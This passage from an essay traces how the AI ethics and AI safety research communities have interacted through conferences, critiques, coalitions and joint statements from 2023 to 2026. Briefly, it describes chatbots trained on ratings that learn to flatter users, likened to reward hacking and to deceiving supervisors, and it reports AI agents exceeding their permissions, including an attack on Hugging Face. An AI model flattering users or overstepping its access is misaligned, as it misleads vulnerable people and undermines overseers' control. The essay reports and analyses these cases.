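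Afterwards Lazar and other participants planned further events to build what the center calls a multidisciplinary subfield. Plans are weaker evidence than joint research, but there is at least one recent example of joint research. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) examines threats to people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Its 30 authors include Hadfield-Menell, Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Maarten Sap, who is known for research on social bias in language technology. The paper shows that people from both fields can write together, but on a subject where they were already close, since both sides worried about disinformation and manipulation well before 2026.

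### An association for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit formed in 2024, has both fields in its name, but its leadership comes mainly from AI safety. Its president, Stuart Russell, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley. He also founded the association, according to the unofficial biography *Stuart J. Russell*. The association's interim executive director runs the Berkeley centre day to day, according to the profile *Mark Nitzberg*. Russell is also connected to ethics as director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, according to the profile *Stuart Russell*.

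The association held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Maria Ressa. According to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind also took part. So did Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Less than two years earlier, his institute had published the pause letter and Mitchell had publicly rejected it. Their participation shows that opponents from 2023 were willing to appear on the same programme.

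The programme had more than 40 talks and specialised tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment. Disinformation interests both fields, but the other four topics belong mainly to AI safety or governance, and none of the five tracks has discrimination, labour or accountability in its title. Some talks did connect the two fields. Evi Micha presented a way to align AI using "linear social choice", which draws on the mathematics of combining many people's preferences, and Aida Brankovic presented guidelines for reducing ethical risks in software that advises doctors.

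Track titles don't show who attended which session. Interpretability researchers could have spent both days with each other, in which case the two fields would have shared a conference without engaging with each other. Attendance was by invitation only, and people had to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Researchers who object to working with AI safety would be unlikely to apply, so a friendly conference is little evidence of their views.

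The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, which included demands for global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research (Center for AI Policy, *IASEAI '25*, 2025). People in both fields could support these demands without agreeing on which harms the standards should cover first.

More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the 2026 conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the conference emphasized governance, safety standards and international "red lines" to keep AI development consistent with human rights. Safety researchers often use "red lines" to mean abilities that no AI system should have, while work in AI ethics more often starts from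 human rights.

The 2026 conference also produced peer-reviewed proceedings, which AAAI Press handles. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, and researchers from both fields can now publish in a shared one. Roytburg and Miller, who published their co-authorship study there, describe the association's community as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment". Their 14-page article begins on page 650, so around 46 papers come before it if the others are about as long. Counting how many of those papers have authors from both fields, or cite both literatures, would be a better test of whether the association joins the two fields than its list of speakers.

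### The case that safety is borrowing

After the workshop, Ahmed and several co-authors set out her account of AI safety at greater length in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: building an online community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI's progress, doing safety research and running prize competitions.

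They illustrate the process with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a university group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of humanity, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers from the same forums. At each stage she meets people with similar assumptions, and she may never meet anyone who studies discrimination.

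Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues judge that the community was still strong. If the same networks influence who gets grants and jobs, safety researchers can start studying bias without hiring anyone who has studied it for ten years.

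That last step is an inference from their account. They chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is the more closed of the two. AI safety's isolation may also have had benefits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths when they built their own intellectual ecosystem.

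Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more hostile argument the same year, in a journal issue that also included the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* describes a complaint in the issue that wealthy industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety if its purpose is undefined. If they are right, a laboratory that adds bias tests to its plans for general intelligence has not started a joint project with AI ethics, because it has kept the goal they oppose.

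The argument about ancestry is a weak reason to dismiss the risk. People can reject eugenics and effective altruism and still fear losing control of a powerful system, and that fear may be correct regardless of who had it first. The argument about testing is stronger and resembles Roel Dobbe's objection to general-purpose AI.

Kroll and colleagues are more concerned with expertise than with ideology. Their title refers to the area under the curve (AUC), a score for how well a model distinguishes between two categories, such as harmful and harmless text. A model can score well and still be part of an unsafe system. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies and the media turn to an unrepresentative technical elite for answers to social problems, and that ignoring experts in sociotechnical systems is "a recipe for disaster". They think narrow technical solutions persist partly because they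 are easier to measure. For example, a team can more easily measure how many harmful requests its filter stops than whether a junior engineer would dare to delay a launch.

Their evidence comes mainly from accidents in other industries. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against a launch in cold weather but lacked the power to stop it. At Chernobyl, by their account, investigators found no specific component that had failed, because the danger lay in how the parts and the operators interacted. Such cases show how disasters can happen when organisations ignore warnings, but not how often AI companies ignore sociotechnical experts or whether the companies that listen have fewer accidents.

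The criticism also applies to AI ethics. Kroll and colleagues warn that bias benchmarks, audits and documents describing a model's training data can become rituals if managers release the product regardless of the results. Gebru and Mitchell helped develop this kind of documentation. A company can therefore borrow the best-known tools of AI ethics and use them as their inventors recommended without changing its decisions.

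### What "social" means in alignment papers

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examine how technical researchers approach social questions. They collected 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to August 2025 from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. They narrowed these to 1,089 using keywords such as "alignment", "moral" and "sociotechnical", then to 790 by topic. Three annotators read the remaining titles and abstracts and found 281 papers on text-based systems with a sociotechnical focus. The table shows how these papers treat alignment.

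| What alignment means in the papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Combining people's preferences and training models to satisfy them | 75 |
| Matching people's values, morals or cultures | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Obeying safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Suiting individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Staying accurate and consistent in conversation | 17 |

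In the 32 papers on safety constraints, "social" usually refers to a standard or policy that the model should follow. Researchers turn it into a set of harmful prompts, a list of requests to refuse or a scoring guide. Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers often take these standards from existing datasets without systematically checking whether they are valid or represent the people concerned. Suppose American annotators decide which questions about religion are offensive, and a company uses their list for a chatbot in Indonesia. The chatbot could get a perfect score by following the list even if Indonesians disagreed with the annotators' choices.

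Dönmez and Falenska don't count how many of the papers checked their standards, and they read only a selection of the safety papers in full, so "often" is their judgement. But the finding supports one of the critics' points, that a safety team can use a social standard without asking the people the standard is supposed to protect.

The 45 papers on bias also often don't explain why a particular difference between groups is wrong. Across the whole collection, the annotators' most common label for what researchers wanted to align was "underspecified". Some of the 66 papers on values, morals and cultures did better, using established surveys or theories from psychology and the social sciences. Those researchers borrowed methods as well as subjects, but more from psychology than from AI ethics.

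"Sociotechnical alignment" is the reviewers' own category, and many of the researchers they cover probably never saw themselves as answering Lazar and Nelson's call. The review also excludes work outside language technology, including most studies of how organisations use AI. It is a better guide to how engineers handle social questions than to the people who call their work sociotechnical safety.

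### Replies to the critics

One reply is that new fields borrow before they merge. A safety researcher who starts with someone else's bias dataset may discover its limits, look for help and end up writing papers with people who understand those limits. This is plausible, but unless its supporters say what should happen next and by when, they could use it to excuse borrowing indefinitely.

A field can also borrow successfully from another without merging with it. Large technology companies keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering, which Kroll and colleagues present as a model for AI. Its founders talked to Google staff who had worked in safety-critical industries and found that the fields shared habits such as disaster drills and learning from failures. Site reliability engineers also use an "error budget", which sets in advance how much failure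 a service may have. If the service exceeds it, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can often overrule them but must explain the decision afterwards. An AI company that borrowed a bias test could borrow this arrangement too, so that the test result might affect a release.

Another reply is that some critics would refuse a joint project if safety researchers offered one. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future inventions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want researchers to focus less on the worst possible consequences and more on the social and technical structures around AI. These critics treat the sociotechnical approach as an alternative to research on existential risk, whereas Lazar and Nelson proposed it as a way to study current and future dangers together. Because both groups use the word "sociotechnical",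 they can look closer than they are.

Safety researchers can't choose questions together with people who think the questions are mistaken, so critics who decline to take part can't fairly cite their own absence as proof of exclusion. Their refusal can still be reasonable, because someone who believes that talk of extinction draws attention away from injured workers might think joining a safety project would make matters worse. Principled refusal also doesn't explain the absence of ethics researchers who would take part if paid.

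Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly enough to include work on bias, so on their definition safety researchers who study bias aren't borrowing from another field. This settles what to call the work, but a laboratory could adopt the definition and still hire no one from AI ethics. Ethics researchers have also borrowed from safety by taking up jailbreaking.

### How to tell a merger from borrowing

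Who makes decisions during a project shows better than a paper's subject whether the field is joint, because safety researchers would write about bias in either case. The table lists five signs and applies them to one of the projects from the Stanford workshop. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind described focus groups with people from marginalised communities in the United States. The groups helped produce rules for how a model should behave, which developers could use when fine-tuning the model (training it further) or releasing it.

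| Sign | In a merger | In borrowing | DeepMind's focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Researchers from both fields, with the people affected | Safety researchers, who consult others later | Probably the company's researchers |
| Who receives the money | Ethics researchers and community groups control part of it | The safety team controls all of it | Probably the company's researchers |
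| Whose methods count as evidence | Both fields' methods can change the conclusion | Only technical tests can | Focus groups, a social science method, shaped the rules |
| Whether affected people take part | From the start, with power to change the design | Late or not at all | Yes, in writing rules for behaviour |
| Who acts on the findings | Someone has a duty to respond | The company may ignore them | The company could use the rules, with no stated duty to do so |

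The project comes closer to a merger in its methods and its choice of participants. Anthropic took a related approach, also presented at the workshop, by having an online crowd write a "constitution" for fine-tuning. The model did modestly better on bias tests than a model that followed a constitution written by researchers. But bias tests can't show whether the crowd would have chosen the same question as the company.

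The focus groups look more like borrowing in how much authority they gave participants. Participants could say how a model should answer people like them, but there is no sign that they could decide whether DeepMind should build it, what data it should learn from or what the people who labelled that data should earn. Someone at the workshop could reasonably have worried that fine-tuning comes too late to remove biases from earlier training. Nathan Lambert of the research institute AI2 said researchers were still unsure how to interpret the results of fine-tuning.

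Wikipedia's ORES project, which Kroll and colleagues use as an example of meaningful participation, gave people more influence. Community members could raise problems, check early versions of the models, adjust the models' settings and relabel the training data. Kroll and colleagues also cite a study of the American AI industry in which participation usually began late, mostly served to collect commercially relevant concerns and rarely included affected people who weren't users. DeepMind's focus groups were better in at least one respect, because the company sought out people from communities that AI developers often overlook. The focus groups would have come closer to merging safety and ethics if participants had helped choose the question and the company had promised beforehand to adopt each rule or explain publicly why it wouldn't.

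## Did anything other than sociotechnical research bring the two sides together?

In 2025 and 2026, deaths that followed long chatbot conversations brought people from AI ethics and AI safety together, because each side could explain the harm in its own terms. So did a proposal in the US Congress to suspend state AI laws, which both sides opposed. Most of the people who came together were campaigners rather than researchers, and their shared demands usually left open which risks should come first.

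### Harm to chatbot users

OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o after at least 13 lawsuits over harm to users. Whether or not the model caused any particular death, AI ethics and AI safety would give different explanations of the case if they followed the diagnostic habits that Roytburg and Miller describe.

A safety researcher would start with the training. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model can then score well by telling users what they want to hear, much as a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can score well by covering its camera. Such a model would agree with a man who has begun to think his neighbours are spying on him, when he needs someone to question the belief. The researcher would propose a better training signal, along with tests that follow a conversation for hours instead of judging one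 answer.

An ethics researcher would start with the company. They would ask why a business that gains from long conversations sold a product that encourages them, whether it knew that some users were children or mentally ill, and who is accountable to the families. Their remedies would include legal liability, age limits and a complaints process that can force a change.

The explanations are compatible. A company that wants people to keep talking to its chatbot may well choose a training signal that rewards flattery, and a court that orders it to pay damages gives it a reason to choose a different one. But researchers in the two fields would draw different lessons from the case. Many in AI safety see a model that flatters its users as an early version of one that deceives the people supervising it. AI ethics researchers would group GPT-4o with other products whose makers profited from vulnerable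 people. The families' claims would remain unresolved even if OpenAI solved the technical problem by eliminating flattery.

Campaigners for AI safety have taken up harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 the "Stochastic Parrots" authors complained that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter had ignored such harms. In March 2026 the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI companies had released systems that had "harmed children and ruined lives" (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). That month Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI, aimed particularly at companion apps.

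The institute has widened what it campaigns on, though perhaps partly to win support for its older cause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in April 2026 that present worries such as job losses might be "the gateway that gets x-risk [existential risk] on the table". The article also describes a long-standing fear in the AI safety community that everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. This fear is the distraction argument in reverse, which suggests that both sides saw themselves as competing for political attention.

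### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into a budget bill. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the ban threatened almost anyone who wanted AI regulation, whatever their reason. The campaign group Demand Progress organised a letter in which more than 140 organisations asked House leaders to reject the ban (*Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC (2025) signed the letter and quoted its warning of both "discrimination" and "unpredictable safety risks".

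Two days later Common Sense Media (2025) published a letter from 77 advocacy groups, an effort it led with Encode and two other organisations. Encode is the closest of the four to AI safety, as it co-sponsored a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024. In June the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led a separate letter from more than 50 civil rights organisations. Its signatories included the NAACP, Color Of Change and Public Citizen, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). These groups' concern with discrimination is close to that of AI ethics.

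On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The amendment came from a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against it.

The vote's margin exaggerates the agreement. Ted Cruz, who had pushed for the ban on state AI laws, urged his colleagues to drop it after a deal to save it collapsed, according to a Politico report quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*. Groups close to AI ethics and AI safety also can't take most of the credit for the ban's defeat. Parents whose children died after online harms and a majority of Republican governors had objected to it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban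 from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

The campaign continued after the vote. In a letter to President Trump later in July, organisations said that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025)). By November the campaign had grown to more than 250 organisations, which opposed adding a similar ban to a defence bill (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025)).

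That shows persistence, but only on a single measure. Groups can defend a state's right to pass AI laws without agreeing on any particular law. One might want audits of hiring software and another might want tests of whether AI models help with biological weapons, and a legislature with time for one AI bill would have to choose between them. The letters also came from campaign organisations, so they are poor evidence of whether FAccT researchers and alignment researchers had grown closer.

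### Two joint statements

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's October newsletter.

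The demand for public support addresses the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' 2023 objection to leaving decisions to experts and companies. The institute's introduction also mentions lost civil liberties and economic disempowerment alongside extinction. But *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names prominent signatories who come mainly from AI safety, politics, religion and entertainment, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. None of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors is on the list. That doesn't prove that ethics researchers stayed away, because the list includes only a few of the thousands who signed, and people who didn't sign may never have considered signing.

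The best-documented refusals came from company heads. The organiser wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI developers to sign, and none had. Several had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. He thinks the new statement separates people who believe a race to superintelligence is unavoidable from people who want no one to race. If safety researchers are dividing over whether to trust the companies, some of them may become easier allies for ethics researchers, who have distrusted the companies for years.

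Dean Ball objected that any real version of the prohibition would be much less attractive than the statement's wording. He couldn't see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that campaigners against child labour didn't first have to define "child" or "labour". That works as a defence of stating a principle, but the vaguer a statement is, the less its signatures show about what the signatories would do together.

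AI ethics had a clearer presence in the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. A coalition wrote its 33 principles over several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify them. Hardin reports that the endorsers included Bengio and Russell as well as Meredith Whittaker, the former Google ethics researcher who now heads the Signal Foundation. Public Citizen, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the labour movement's AFL-CIO Tech Institute also supported it. The principles include labelling bots so that people know when they are dealing with one, imposing criminal liability on executives responsible for certain serious harms, and forbidding companies to exploit children through emotional attachment to AI.

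In 2023 Whittaker had dismissed the sudden fear of extinction, saying "ghost stories are contagious" (OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk* (2023)). Her endorsement doesn't mean she changed her mind. She could support liability for harm and limits on corporate power without thinking that AI might end humanity, while Bengio could support the same principles because he thinks it might.

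The workshops make the coalition behind the declaration the most promising of these alliances, and Public Citizen's role in both the coalition and the campaign over state laws suggests some continuity. But the coalition's breadth limits what it can do. At the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both demanded restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development and no Chinese access to American AI, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

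### Forecasters who disagree about the future

A smaller collaboration, between two teams with opposing forecasts for AI, went into more depth. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Members of both teams then wrote "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" together (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

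It began at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had attended, brought the writers together and drafted the text, according to the note at the end of the Asterisk magazine version. The writers agreed on eleven points. Several concern "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

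| Subject | What both groups accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Median estimates from 2030 to 2035 in one group; no expectation of it soon in the other |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match experts on most existing tests within a few years | How much this says about doing a real job |
| Alignment | Unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on strong AGI |
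| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether progress would explode or run into limits outside the laboratory |
| Rules for developers | Openness about safety measures, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | How far any of this would suffice for strong AGI |

They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems on its own and that governments need more technical expertise. These agreements are substantial because each group could reasonably have rejected them. A sceptic might have called alignment research a waste of money, and a believer in short timelines might have said that audits were too slow to matter.

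The writers also said they were continuing to work together on measurements that would show which of the two futures was approaching. This goes beyond a joint statement and resembles Bristow and colleagues' advice to test factual disputes instead of arguing about them. But the collaboration connects AI safety with scepticism about AI's speed, which is different from AI ethics. None of the eleven points deals with discrimination, data workers' pay or unequal access to AI. Safety and ethics researchers could use the article as a model for a similar exercise, but they would have to include disagreements about values as well as forecasts.

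### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other company heads then called for slower development. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents exceeded their permissions, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to Texas Public Radio, Coxon's claims intensified a debate already under way.

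People who already distrusted the companies could hear an executive's warning as advertising. In May, the linguist Emily Bender had called such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and argued that they drew attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. That same month, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel on AI's existential threat that the socialist senator Sanders had held with the safety campaigner Tegmark. They objected to the alliance, presenting the panel as a further stage in Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

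Other objections came from people with no stake in AI ethics. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe doubted that AI agents were acting of their own volition, but accepted that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with such tools. People who oppose warnings of existential risk are therefore not necessarily on the same side. Bender wants more attention to the harm that AI companies do, while the Trump administration wants fewer restrictions on them.

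Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a third reading of the warnings in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They think the people raising the alarm may be sincere but wrong, and may be making AI safety harder to achieve. Much of the essay still defends safety concerns. Governments ignored most of the recommendations they received on pandemics after 2009, although experts in 2019 estimated that adequate preparation would cost only one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is even less well prepared. They even think Amodei's suggestion that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet is worth studying.

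They disagree with much of AI safety about the remedy as well as about extinction risk. Because they see AI as amplifying existing dangers, they object to treating AI-assisted biological attacks as an alignment problem. In their view, better pandemic preparation would help whether the pathogen came from a laboratory, a terrorist using a chatbot, or nature.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about publicity is a new version of the distraction argument. They judge that Coxon's resignation and predictions received vastly more attention than the agents' attacks over the summer, even though the attacks had actually happened and extinction was only a prediction. This time the neglected subject is cyberattacks, which are an AI safety concern. But the essay doesn't show that the attacks would have received more coverage if Coxon had said nothing. They themselves also attribute the public's indifference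 to the fact that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people.

### Traces of sociotechnical research

There is little sign that sociotechnical research produced the campaign over state laws. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, dated 22 May 2025, Kasirzadeh argued that a broader idea of safety would make coalitions easier, because specialists in ethics, security and engineering would see their expertise recognised. By then the organisations behind the first letter had already put discrimination and safety risks in the same sentence. They were trying to defeat a ban, and giving many reasons to oppose it helped them recruit more groups.

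Research had a somewhat larger role in the response to chatbot harm, because the laboratories' studies of emotional reliance gave people in both fields something to measure. But the political interest more likely came from lawsuits and bereaved parents than from those studies.

The joint article does contain a sociotechnical idea, but the two groups disagree over it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, so developers couldn't create it in a laboratory just by enlarging a model and would need to learn from the system's use in the world, which takes time. The "AI 2027" group expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI has automated AI research. Studying technology in its social setting gave Narayanan and Kapoor a reason to doubt that forecast, but the two groups agreed on audits and whistleblowers without having to settle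 the question.

The clearest sign is in Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, which uses Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk to describe the slow decay of institutions. One of their examples is journalism, which loses readers when chatbots answer questions that used to send people to news sites. Kasirzadeh proposed the idea to reconcile the two sides, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the slow damage is real and still reject existential risk from AI.
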